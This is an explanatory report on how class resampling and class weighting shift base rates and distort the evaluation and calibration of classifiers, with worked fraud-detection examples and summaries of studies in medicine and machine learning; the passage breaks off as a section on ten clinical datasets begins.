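# How class resampling distorts the evaluation and calibration of classifiers

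## Class resampling and the terms used to measure a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns cases to classes, such as fraudulent or genuine for a payment, or tumour or no tumour for a scan. Class resampling changes how much of each class a dataset contains by duplicating, discarding or synthesising examples. People resample training data mostly to help a model learn to recognise a rare class. They resample test data to give a benchmark a convenient mix of classes, or to imitate a population with a different mix. When there are two classes, the positive class is by convention the one the classifier is meant to detect, usually the rarer one.

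Suppose a bank trains a fraud detector on data that is half fraud and half genuine payments, then tests it on 1,000 frauds and 1,000 genuine payments that were not in the training data. The detector flags 900 of the frauds and 50 of the genuine payments, so about 95% of its flags are right. The bank then runs it on 10,000 live payments, of which 100 are frauds. If the detector flags the same share of each kind of payment as it did in the test, it flags 90 frauds and 495 genuine payments, and only about 15% of its flags are right. The percentage falls because frauds make up a much smaller share of the live payments than of the test data.

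*Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes a very similar case. A service searches radar images from the Sentinel-1 satellites for internal waves, which travel below the sea surface and leave a pattern of rough and smooth bands on top. The service trained and tested its classifier on equal numbers of images with and without waves, a ratio it fixed before anyone knew how common the waves were. They turned out to appear in roughly one image in twenty. On the balanced test, 79% of the classifier's detections were right, but in operation only 19% were. The true operational figure is probably lower still, because the 19% covers only images that experts had reviewed, and they tend to review the ones most likely to show waves.

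### Three base rates

The base rate, written π, is the proportion of positives in a population or dataset. Medical researchers call it prevalence. The bank must distinguish three base rates: the training base rate, in the data used to fit the model (0.5); the test base rate, in the data used to evaluate it (0.5); and the deployment base rate, in actual use (0.01).

Resampling the training or test data changes only the base rate of that dataset. The deployment base rate is a fact about the world, so changing a dataset does not affect it.

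*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) resamples the test set for classifiers that sort white blood cells into five types. It draws one version with 20% of each type and another with 62% neutrophils and 1% basophils, roughly the mix in a healthy adult. It samples without replacement, so no cell appears twice, and a small supply of a rare type can keep its share below the target.

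Plain accuracy measures performance at the dataset's own base rate, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) presents testing on a balanced set as the simplest way to be more neutral about that rate. The motive is reasonable, but a balanced set also has a base rate, one half, which is unrealistic for most detectors.

An analyst who means to change the base rate of only the training data can also change that of the test data by resampling the whole dataset before splitting it. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) checked 110 published applications of SMOTE, a resampling method explained below. In 46 of them, the researchers resampled before splitting, and 46 reported results on resampled test data. Resampling before the split can also contaminate the training data with copies or close variants of test examples.

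### Four ways to rebalance training data

People usually rebalance classes because a model can score well while ignoring the rare class. *SMOTE* (Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues, 2011; first appeared in 2002) gives the example of mammogram images in which 98% of the pixels are normal, so a classifier that always answers "normal" is 98% accurate but finds no cancer. Practitioners often report that off-the-shelf learning algorithms produce classifiers that almost always predict the common class. Xia and Klusowski (2026), in *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning*, argue that people who rebalance implicitly want a classifier that would perform well in a hypothetical population with equally common classes. Equal classes are the most common target, though any ratio is possible.

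Random undersampling deletes randomly chosen examples of the common class until the classes reach the desired ratio. It is simple, it speeds up training, and every remaining example is real. But it also loses data. For example, balancing 100 frauds against 9,900 genuine payments discards 9,800 of the genuine ones.

Random oversampling instead draws extra examples from the rare class with replacement, so the same cases appear several times. It keeps all the data, but the model can overfit by learning the repeated cases rather than the class they came from. The two methods are easy to combine. Chawla and colleagues describe an oil-spill project with 42 real slicks and 2,471 look-alikes, whose researchers drew 100 examples from each group, repeating some of the slicks.

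SMOTE, short for Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, creates new rare-class examples in place of copies. It takes a real minority example x<sub>i</sub>, picks one of its nearest minority neighbours x<sub>j</sub> at random (the original version considers five), and places a new point somewhere on the straight line between them:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad \lambda \text{ uniform between } 0 \text{ and } 1$$

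With λ = 0.5, SMOTE combines a £200 fraud at 1 a.m. with a neighbouring £300 fraud at 3 a.m. to add a £250 fraud at 2 a.m. This is meant to help the model learn a broader region for the rare class than it would from duplicates. Interpolation makes sense only where the points in between are plausible. MIT's lecture notes *Class Imbalance, Outliers, and Distribution Shift* point out that averaging the pixels of two dog photographs is unlikely to give a picture of a dog.

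Class weighting leaves the dataset unchanged and multiplies each rare-class example's contribution to the loss, the measure of error that training tries to minimise. With 100 frauds and 9,900 genuine payments, a weight of 99 per fraud makes the classes count equally, much as if each fraud appeared 99 times. Weighting isn't strictly resampling, but it shifts the effective training base rate in the same way. People choose it because it needs no extra data and is often a single setting in the software. Weighting and duplication are not quite equivalent for neural networks, which learn from small random batches. The MIT notes warn that weights make the effective learning rate jump between batches, and describe drawing balanced batches as an alternative.

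All four methods, when they boost a rare class, also tend to push up the probabilities that the model assigns to it.

### Scores, thresholds and counts

Most classifiers first produce a score, a number that is higher when a case looks more like a positive. Many scores lie between 0 and 1 and are meant as probabilities. The classifier then flags every case whose score is above a threshold.

The threshold should depend on how harmful each type of error is. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A threshold of 10% for advanced surgery means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each woman with a malignant tumour. Using the software default of 0.5 means treating false positives and false negatives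 as equally bad, which they almost never are in medicine.

Once there is a threshold, every case falls into one of four cells. These are the counts from the bank's balanced test:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraudulent | 900 (true positives) | 100 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Genuine | 50 (false positives) | 950 (true negatives) | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of positives that the classifier flags, which here is 900/1,000, or 0.90. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that it flags, here 50/1,000, or 0.05. Medical papers usually report specificity, which is one minus the FPR.

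Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, which here is 900/950, or about 0.95. It is easy to confuse with the TPR because both have 900 as the numerator, but the TPR is measured over all cases known to be positive, and precision over all flagged cases. Precision is more relevant to a fraud investigator or a doctor, who sees a flag and has to decide whether to believe it. Precision fell in the opening example because it combines counts from both rows of the table and so depends on the base rate.

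Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, which here is (900 + 950)/2,000 = 0.925. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares it gets right within each class. It is also 0.925 here because the classes are the same size. Some papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and TPR.

All of these change when the threshold moves. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots TPR against FPR at every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, counting ties as half. If two frauds score 0.9 and 0.4 and two genuine payments score 0.6 and 0.1, the fraud scores higher in three of the four pairs of one fraud and one genuine payment, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the scores don't separate the classes, and 1 means that they separate them perfectly.

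The precision-recall curve is a relative of this, with precision plotted against TPR. The area under it goes by AUPRC or PR-AUC.

### Whether the probabilities mean what they say

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, although no woman would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery. Other measures are needed to check whether the probabilities are accurate.

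Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among all payments to which a calibrated detector assigns 0.3, about 30% are fraudulent. Calibration is always relative to a particular population, and it is separate from the ability to tell cases apart. A model that gives every payment the base rate as its probability is calibrated but can't distinguish fraudulent payments from legitimate ones. ADNEX had the opposite problem when Van Calster and colleagues examined it on 894 patients. Its AUROC was 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied.

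Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the disagreement. The analyst sorts the cases into bins by predicted probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the observed share of positives, and averages the gaps, weighting by bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\,\right|$$

Here n<sub>b</sub> is the number of cases in bin b, N is the total, p̄<sub>b</sub> is the average prediction in the bin and ȳ<sub>b</sub> is the observed share of positives. Suppose one bin holds 800 payments with an average prediction of 0.05, and 10% of the payments are frauds. A second bin holds 200 payments with an average prediction of 0.60, and half are frauds. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06.

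ECE depends on how the analyst draws the bins and which predicted probability is used. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) shows one set of predictions that is perfectly calibrated under two common definitions but not under a third. Some papers check the probability of whichever class the model rates most likely. In this report, ECE uses the probability of the positive class, which is the natural choice for a detector of something rare.

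The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. A prediction of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04 if the payment is fraudulent and 0.64 if it is genuine. Lower scores are better. The score depends on both calibration and how well the model separates the classes, so a bad score can come from either. An advantage of the score is that predicting the true probabilities minimises it on average.

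### Label shift

The class-conditional distribution p(x|y) is the distribution of the inputs x (such as the amount and time of a payment, or the pixels of an X-ray) within one class y. In fraud detection, there is one such distribution for frauds and another for genuine payments. The term is used to describe what changes between one dataset and another.

Label shift is a change in the base rates that leaves every class-conditional distribution unchanged. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate it with a pneumonia detector trained on data from a time when 0.1% of patients had the disease. During a later outbreak, many more patients have pneumonia, but a pneumonia patient's X-ray looks the same as before. The label shift assumption is most natural when the class causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms.

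Random duplication and random deletion produce this kind of shift. Selection depends only on an example's label, so which frauds are copied, or which genuine payments are dropped, is a matter of chance. On average, the frauds in the new dataset look like those in the old one, and there are just more or fewer of them. A finite draw will vary around that average, and copies add no new information. The resemblance is no longer guaranteed once the inputs influence the selection, for instance if an analyst deletes the genuine payments that look least like fraud.

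SMOTE also doesn't guarantee that the rare class keeps its original distribution. It adds points on lines between real examples, and as Intharah and colleagues summarise the theory, these points do not in general follow the distribution of the real class. SMOTE therefore changes the base rate and somewhat alters the rare class.

Under label shift, the distribution of scores within each class also stays the same. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, states this for any fixed function of the inputs, which includes a trained classifier's score. The bank example depends on this property because it applies the rates of 90% and 5% from the test to live payments.

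Real populations can differ in other ways. In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes while the probability of each class given the inputs, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, a self-driving car trained on sunny streets may have to recognise the same objects in snow. In concept shift, p(y|x) changes while the distribution of the inputs stays the same. For example, during a pandemic people may browse the same travel websites as before but stop buying tickets.

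## How rebalancing the training data changes predicted probabilities

Random undersampling and random oversampling produce label shift, so their effect on an ideal model can be calculated exactly. An ideal model is one that outputs the true probabilities for the population its training data represent. In real models, the effect matches the calculation only partly, and how closely depends on the learning algorithm.

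### The change in the odds

The calculation is easiest in odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.9 is odds of 9, and a probability of 0.01 is odds of 1/99. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case with inputs x is positive are

$$\frac{p(1|x)}{p(0|x)} = \frac{p(x|1)}{p(x|0)} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more typical x is of positives than of negatives. It contains only the class-conditional distributions, so label shift does not affect it. The second factor is the odds of a positive before anyone has looked at the inputs. If the base rate moves from π to π′, only this second factor changes, and so

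$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

The multiplier is the same for every case, so cases keep their order and the AUROC of an ideal model does not change.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved an equivalent formula and pointed out that it can be used with the ratio of p(x|1) to p(x|0), without their separate values. The old prediction already contains this ratio. Elkan also stressed that the theorem concerns true probabilities. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, warn that the formula does not account for errors in the model, so a model that was wrong before the adjustment will generally be wrong after it.

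For undersampling, Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015), in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, wrote the rule in terms of β, the share of negatives that the analyst keeps. Keeping a share β of the negatives divides the odds by β. If p is the true probability in the original population and p<sub>s</sub> the one in the undersampled data, then

$$p_s = \frac{p}{p+\beta(1-p)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad p = \frac{\beta p_s}{1-p_s+\beta p_s}$$

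If the bank balances its 100 frauds and 9,900 genuine payments this way, β = 1/99 and every payment's odds of fraud become 99 times higher. Copying each fraud until there are 9,900 of them would have the same effect on an ideal model. To recover the real probabilities, the bank divides the odds by 99:

| Output of the balanced model | Its odds | Odds divided by 99 | True probability |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
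| 0.5 | 1 | 0.0101 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.0909 | 0.083 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 10.1 | 0.91 |

A payment that the balanced model rates as 90% likely to be fraud has about a one in twelve chance of being fraudulent. A payment rated at 50% looks equally typical of both classes, so its real probability of fraud is the base rate.

### Rebalancing as a change of threshold

For an ideal model, rebalancing changes decisions only by moving the threshold. If the bank flags every payment that scores above 0.5 on the balanced model, it flags exactly the payments whose real probability is above 0.01 (first row of the table). It could have flagged the same payments by training on the original data and lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01.

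Elkan turned this into a recipe. Suppose the software always uses a threshold t<sub>0</sub>, but the user wants the decisions that a threshold t would give on the original probabilities. The user should then multiply the number of negatives in the training data by

$$\frac{t}{1-t} \times \frac{1-t_0}{t_0}$$

With the default of 0.5, the second fraction is 1. The 10% threshold for surgery on ovarian tumours, for example, would mean keeping one benign tumour in nine in the training data. The right amount of undersampling thus depends on how harmful each kind of error is, and equal classes are right only by coincidence. Balancing the bank's data means accepting up to 99 false alarms for each fraud caught. If frauds became ten times rarer and the bank balanced its data again, it would be accepting up to 999, even though a false alarm would cost no less than before.

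Williams (2021), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, notes that, for a given test set, the class ratio of the training data changes where a fixed threshold falls on an ideal model's ROC and precision-recall curves but does not change the curves. Roughly the same seems to be true of many real models. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, tested logistic regression and tree-based models on simulated data and on data from a stroke trial, and found that random resampling did not generally improve AUROC.

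### Logistic regression and its intercept

Logistic regression follows the ideal more closely than most methods. It multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds the results to a constant called the intercept, and treats the sum as the logarithm of the odds. Multiplying all odds by 99 is the same as adding ln 99, about 4.6, to every sum. The model can do this by raising its intercept without changing the coefficients.

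King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommended exploiting this to save effort in political science. Their example is a dataset of 303,814 pairs of countries, one entry per pair and year, of which only 1,042 were at war. A researcher can collect data on all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, fit an ordinary logistic regression, and then correct the intercept b<sub>0</sub>:

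$$b_0^{\text{corrected}} = b_0 - \ln\left[\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}\right]$$

Here π is the share of wars in the population and π′ is their share in the sample. King and Zeng (2001) report that epidemiologists usually credit the idea to Prentice and Pyke (1979), and econometricians to Manski and Lerman (1977).

Probabl's tutorial *Imbalanced classification* shows why practitioners can still believe that undersampling has improved their model. It simulates a million cases, 2.5% of them positive, from a known logistic model. An ordinary logistic regression recovers the true coefficients and is well calibrated, but at a threshold of 0.5 it finds almost none of the positives. After undersampling to seven positives for every ten negatives, the same method finds half of them, with a precision of 6%. The coefficients are still close to the true ones, and only the intercept is badly off.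 By the odds rule, this undersampling multiplies the odds by about 27, so lowering the first model's threshold to about 3.5% should flag nearly the same cases. Once the tutorial recalibrates the undersampled model, that model again finds almost no positives at a threshold of 0.5.

Logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events in small samples, but this bias is usually much smaller than the distortion from balancing. King and Zeng give a rough approximation of the bias for a simple model with one input. With 10 positives among 1,000 cases, it implies that the predicted odds are about 5% too low. Balancing the same data multiplies the predicted odds by 99.

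If the model has the wrong form, rebalancing can change the other coefficients as well as the intercept, and with them the ranking of cases. Suppose the log-odds of fraud rise with the amount of a payment along a curve, but the bank fits a straight line. The line can't match the curve everywhere, and the mix of classes influences where it is wrong. King and Zeng note that correcting the intercept is slightly less robust in this situation than weighting the sampled cases back to their population shares.

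### What undersampling throws away

Even when the formula holds, a smaller dataset gives noisier estimates, and how much noisier depends on how many negatives remain for each positive. When a model compares the average payment amount of the two classes, the variance of the estimated difference is roughly proportional to 1/n<sub>1</sub> + 1/n<sub>0</sub>, where n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>0</sub> are the class sizes. With 100 frauds, cutting the genuine payments from 9,900 to 100 nearly doubles this variance, while cutting them to 500 raises it by only 19%. This fits King and Zeng's advice that, when collecting negatives takes resources, having more than about two to five times as many negatives as positives is seldom worthwhile. But the bank already has its 9,900 genuine payments, so deleting some of them saves only computing time.

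Dal Pozzolo and colleagues argue that undersampling can sometimes improve the ranking of cases despite the lost data. Take two payments with true probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002. In the balanced data these become 0.090 and 0.166, so the gap between them grows from 0.001 to about 0.075. If the errors in the estimated probabilities grow by less than the gap does, the model is less likely to put the two payments in the wrong order. For small gaps the condition is

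$$\frac{\beta}{(p+\beta(1-p))^2} > \sqrt{\frac{\nu_s}{\nu}}$$

where ν and ν<sub>s</sub> are the variances of the estimates without and with undersampling. High probabilities get squeezed together instead, so undersampling tends to help with cases that are unlikely to be positive and to hurt with the rest.

They tested this on simulated data with 5% positives and training sets of 1,000. Full balancing met the condition for 89% of the test points, and among those, the rank correlation between estimated and true probabilities rose from 0.30 to 0.75. This is a large gain, but the argument assumes that errors are equally large for both payments on the probability scale. In a logistic regression, an error in the log-odds has less effect on the probability as the probability approaches zero. Undersampling also adds the same constant to both payments' log-odds, so it does not widen the gap between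 them in a way that would help the model. They conclude that the average benefit is hard to predict because it depends on the classifier and on where the test cases lie.

When a dataset has very few positives, undersampling can leave very little training data. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, used it to balance a dataset with 34 positives among 2,417 cases. This left about 50 training examples, and the resulting model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.395. Liu attributes the error to the small training set, because another balanced sample of the same size gave 0.397. But since both samples were balanced, the comparison can't separate the effect of losing data from the effect of changing the base rate. A model that learned only the new base rate would predict 0.5 for every case. The true rate is 1.4%, so its ECE would be about 0.49 however much data it had.

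### Trees and repeated examples

A decision tree applies a series of tests to a case's inputs until the case reaches a leaf, then predicts from the classes of the training examples in that leaf. Elkan found that base rates have little effect on which tests a standard algorithm chooses, and none under one splitting criterion. Pruning, which removes branches after the tree is grown, is very sensitive to base rates. If one class is rare, pruning can reduce the tree to a single leaf that always predicts the common class. Rebalancing the training data can prevent this, but so can leaving the tree unpruned.

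Repeated examples have a different effect on trees that grow until every leaf contains only one class. A leaf that contains only one fraud already predicts fraud with certainty, so adding 98 copies of that fraud doesn't change its prediction. If the tree's splits also stay the same, a new payment gets the same prediction as before.

A random forest, which averages many such trees, does respond somewhat to the copying. It usually trains each tree on a random sample drawn with replacement, and a fraud that appears once in the data turns up in only about 63% of the samples. With 99 copies, it turns up in nearly all of them. More trees then predict fraud for payments close to it, but the effect is far from a 99-fold increase in every payment's odds.

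Liu's results fit this account. One of the datasets has 8,000 cases, 24% of them positive, so undersampling still leaves roughly 3,000 for training. Random undersampling and random oversampling both aimed for equal classes, so an ideal model would make the same predictions after either. Averaged over two methods that combine many trees, random forest and gradient boosting, the ECE was 0.022 without resampling, 0.050 after oversampling and 0.123 after undersampling. Some of the difference between oversampling and undersampling may come from the lost data, but the trees probably shifted less toward the new base rate when it came from copied cases.

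### Why SMOTE is not a pure change of base rate

SMOTE can place synthetic points where real positives are rare. Suppose some frauds are £5 payments that test a stolen card, and others are £2,000 purchases. If a £5 fraud has a £2,000 fraud among its nearest neighbours, SMOTE can create a synthetic £1,000 fraud, even though nearly all real £1,000 payments may be genuine.

Interpolation also makes the synthetic points less spread out than the real ones. If the bank had only six frauds, the five nearest neighbours of each would be all the others, and SMOTE would interpolate between random pairs. For a point a fraction λ of the way between two independent draws from the real class, the variance of each input is (1 − λ)² + λ² times that of the class. This factor averages two thirds when λ is uniformly random between 0 and 1. The variance shrinks less when the class is large and neighbours are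 close together.

Write q(x|1) for the distribution of positives after SMOTE, real and synthetic together. Bayes' rule then gives the odds for an ideal model trained on the new data:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)} \times \frac{q(x|1)}{p(x|1)}$$

The last factor varies with x, so no single multiplier can undo it. It is above 1 where SMOTE has added too many points and below 1 at the edges of the class, where SMOTE has added too few. The factor can change the ranking of cases as well as their probabilities.

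Liu tested whether the ordinary correction still works after SMOTE by applying it to gradient boosting models trained on the resampled data. The average expected calibration error (ECE) across five datasets went from 0.090 to 0.096, not a significant change, but on the 8,000-case dataset it rose from 0.035 to 0.082. Liu hypothesizes that this is because SMOTE changes p(x|1), the distribution of features within the positive class.

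The explanation is plausible, but SMOTE may also have shifted the trees' predictions much less than the odds rule implies, as random oversampling did. Dividing the odds by the full factor would then overcorrect. Testing the correction after random oversampling, which doesn't change p(x|1), would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Networks that fit their training data perfectly

Class weights can likewise have little lasting effect on neural networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After enough passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones on this measure.

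The weights could have had little effect because cats and dogs are easy to tell apart. If the odds are a million to one that a picture shows a dog, a weight of 256 on cats should not change the answer. Byrd and Lipton therefore repeated the experiment with 5% of the training labels flipped. The odds that a dog picture is labeled "dog" are then at most 19 to 1, so an ideal model should change its decisions once the weight on cats exceeds 19, but the weights still had little effect on the networks' decisions.

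This happens because a network that already classifies every training example correctly can keep reducing its loss by making its outputs more extreme. Each example's loss shrinks exponentially as its output moves away from the boundary, so the examples nearest the boundary soon account for nearly all the loss. A weight of 256 offsets a difference of only about 5.5 in log-odds between two examples, and these differences keep growing. Regardless of the weights, the boundary ends up as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides.

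Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a version of this for linear models. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, the weights affect how quickly training approaches the final boundary but not where it lies. If the classes overlap, the weights shift the intercept, much as in ordinary logistic regression. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated several of Byrd and Lipton's experiments, including some with classes of unequal size, and again found that the effect of weighting faded during training.

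Training often stops before the effect of the class weights has gone. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model, to recognise when two sentences have the same meaning. People usually train it on such a task for three or four passes through the data, but the more extreme weights took over 100 passes to lose their influence. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, preserved some of the effect because it stops the outputs from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. An analyst therefore can't tell from the class weights alone how far a network's odds have moved.

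Deleting examples had a more lasting effect in the same experiments. When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the cat or dog images from the training data, the networks assigned more test images to the larger class, and giving the smaller class more weight did not restore the balance. Deletion changes which examples lie near the boundary, and weighting can't undo this because it only changes how much each remaining example counts.

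## What experiments show about calibration after rebalanced training

By the odds rule, an ideal model trained on balanced classes overestimates the probability of the rare class in the original population by a known amount. Since 2022, several research groups have measured how closely real models follow this rule. Most of these groups work in medicine, where doctors act on predicted risks, and they usually describe the error with two numbers.

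The calibration intercept is the constant that, when added to every predicted log-odds, makes the average prediction equal the observed share of positives. It is 0 if the average prediction is already right and negative if it is too high. An intercept of −1 means the predicted odds are about 2.7 times too high.

The calibration slope describes how spread out the predictions are. If the slope is 0.5, a difference of 2 in predicted log-odds corresponds on average to a real difference of only 1, so the model is too confident in both directions. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too cautious. For an ideal model, balancing the classes changes only the intercept and leaves the slope at 1.

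### Logistic regression

Researchers had rarely connected rebalancing with calibration before van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) published *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. Wallace and Dahabreh (2014) had concluded that undersampling improves probability estimates for the rare class, because it lowered the Brier score computed on the positives alone. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues reply that the lower score shows only that the positives received higher probabilities; a model that predicts 1 for everyone has a perfect Brier score on the positives.

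Their main example uses data on 3,369 premenopausal women with an ovarian tumour, 20% of them malignant. They trained logistic regressions on 2,695 of the women, using age, the size of the tumour and the number of small growths on it, and tested on the other 674. They did this with the original training data and after balancing it by random undersampling, random oversampling or SMOTE:

| Training data | Threshold | TPR | FPR | AUROC | Calibration intercept |
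|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.5 | 31% | 4% | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| Original | 0.192 | 71% | 24% | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| Undersampled | 0.5 | 71% | 26% | 0.79 | −1.50 |
| Oversampled | 0.5 | 70% | 23% | 0.80 | −1.37 |
| SMOTE | 0.5 | 69% | 22% | 0.79 | −1.32 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the resampled models find more than twice as many cancers as the model trained on the original data. But that model finds about as many when its threshold is lowered to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in its training data. The remaining differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance, since the test set contains only 140 malignant tumours. The intercepts are also close to −1.44, the value for an ideal model.

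The inflated probabilities matter once a doctor applies a clinically meaningful threshold. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured this with net benefit, which takes the number of true positives, subtracts the false positives weighted by the odds of the threshold, and divides by the number of patients. Treating nobody scores zero. At thresholds of 0.3 and above, the models trained on balanced data scored below zero, so patients would have been better off without them. By the odds rule, a predicted risk of 30% from such a model corresponds to a true risk of about 9%. A doctor willing to refer two or three women unnecessarily for each cancer would therefore be referring some groups with about ten unnecessary referrals for each cancer.

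They also simulated 24 situations, with 2,500 or 5,000 training cases, 3 to 24 predictors, and positives making up 1%, 10% or 30% of the population. They repeated each one 2,000 times and tested the models on 100,000 new cases. The median intercepts after resampling were again about as low as the odds rule implies, or lower:

| Share of positives | Intercept of an ideal model after balancing | Median intercepts in the simulations |
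|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower |
| 10% | −2.2 | −2.1 or lower |
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |

Without resampling, the medians lay between −0.05 and 0.03. Resampling didn't raise the median AUROC in any of the 24 situations, and undersampling often lowered it. In the worst situation, with 24 predictors and an average of 25 positives, undersampling left only about 50 training cases. The median AUROC of ordinary logistic regression fell from 0.69 to 0.59, and in 62% of the runs the model could separate the remaining cases perfectly, which pushes its probabilities toward 0 and 1.

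Rebalancing was unlikely to improve the ranking in these simulations, because the outcomes came from a logistic model and logistic regression already had the right form. The ovarian data don't have this limitation, but they are only one dataset with three predictors.

Piccininni and colleagues proposed a plug-in correction that uses the odds formula to convert each predicted risk back to the original base rate. It needs no new data, but it works only to the extent that the model's predictions reflect the base rate of the resampled training data.

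### Other learning algorithms

Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, extended the simulations to five more algorithms. Three are in general use: random forests, the gradient boosting program XGBoost, and support vector machines, which separate the classes with a wide margin. The other two, RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble, combine many models and undersample the common class internally. They tested each algorithm without resampling and with four kinds of it, including a version of SMOTE that afterwards deletes examples whose nearest neighbours mostly belong to the other class.

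They simulated 18 situations, again 2,000 times each, with 8 or 16 predictors and positives making up 50%, 20% or 2% of the data. The inputs of the positives and negatives differed in both average and spread, so a logistic regression without squared terms had slightly the wrong form. This makes the simulation a fairer test of rebalancing.

When 20% of cases were positive, the four algorithms that don't undersample internally were well calibrated on the original data. Nearly every model with some form of rebalancing overestimated the risk. RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble overestimated it even without resampling beforehand. Their median intercepts were −1.27 and −1.3, close to the ideal model's −1.39.

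The exception was the random forest trained after random oversampling, which stayed well calibrated. This fits the explanation that fully grown trees respond only weakly to copied examples. But when Carriero and colleagues used real data on deaths within 90 days of admission to intensive care, every rebalanced model overestimated the risk, including the oversampled random forest. They trained the models on 976 patients, 17% of whom died, and tested them on another 33,122.

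With 2% positives, the results varied more between algorithms. Each cell gives the median AUROC followed by the median calibration slope, for training sets of 1,797 cases with 8 predictors:

| | Original | Undersampled | Oversampled | SMOTE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 / 0.90 | 0.82 / 0.54 | 0.84 / 0.72 | 0.84 / 0.62 |
| Support vector machine | 0.71 / 1.41 | 0.84 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.14 | 0.80 / 0.16 |
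| Random forest | 0.78 / 0.63 | 0.82 / 1.18 | 0.81 / 0.53 | 0.80 / 0.48 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 / 0.84 | 0.79 / 0.52 | 0.76 / 0.25 | 0.78 / 0.22 |

The training sets contained only about 36 positives, and even the models trained on the original data had unstable calibration curves, although their intercepts centred on zero. Resampling improved how well the support vector machine and the random forest ranked observations, but made XGBoost's ranking worse. The support vector machine improved greatly, but only enough to match a logistic regression trained on the original data.

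### Errors that recalibration left in place

Carriero and colleagues then recalibrated every model by adding a constant to its log-odds. They fitted the constant on the same validation data they used for scoring, so the average prediction matched the observed event rate exactly. The models' Brier scores became similar. But adding a constant can't change the calibration slope, and many of the models trained on resampled data still had very poor slopes.

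The support vector machine had a calibration slope of 0.14 after random oversampling. If its predicted odds for one patient are 1,000 times those for another, the real odds differ on average by a factor of only about 2.6. Multiplying all the predicted odds by a constant cannot correct this, because the ratios between patients stay the same.

Shifting the log-odds, which is also all that the plug-in correction does, was often not enough to restore calibration after oversampling or SMOTE. This does not show that recalibration fails in general, since Platt scaling, a common method that fits a slope as well as a constant, would also have corrected the average slope. In a few situations, the recalibrated model was slightly better calibrated than one trained on the original data. This happened after undersampling with support vector machines and random forests, and after oversampling with random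 forests.

### Ten clinical datasets

Simulated patients are simpler than real ones, and the intensive care data were a single case. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) therefore retrained models for ten clinical prediction tasks, using data from 605,842 patients. They invited the developers of several published models to take part and change only the class balance of the training data. The methods ranged from logistic regression to TabPFN, a model pretrained to make predictions from tables. All the test data kept their original class balance.

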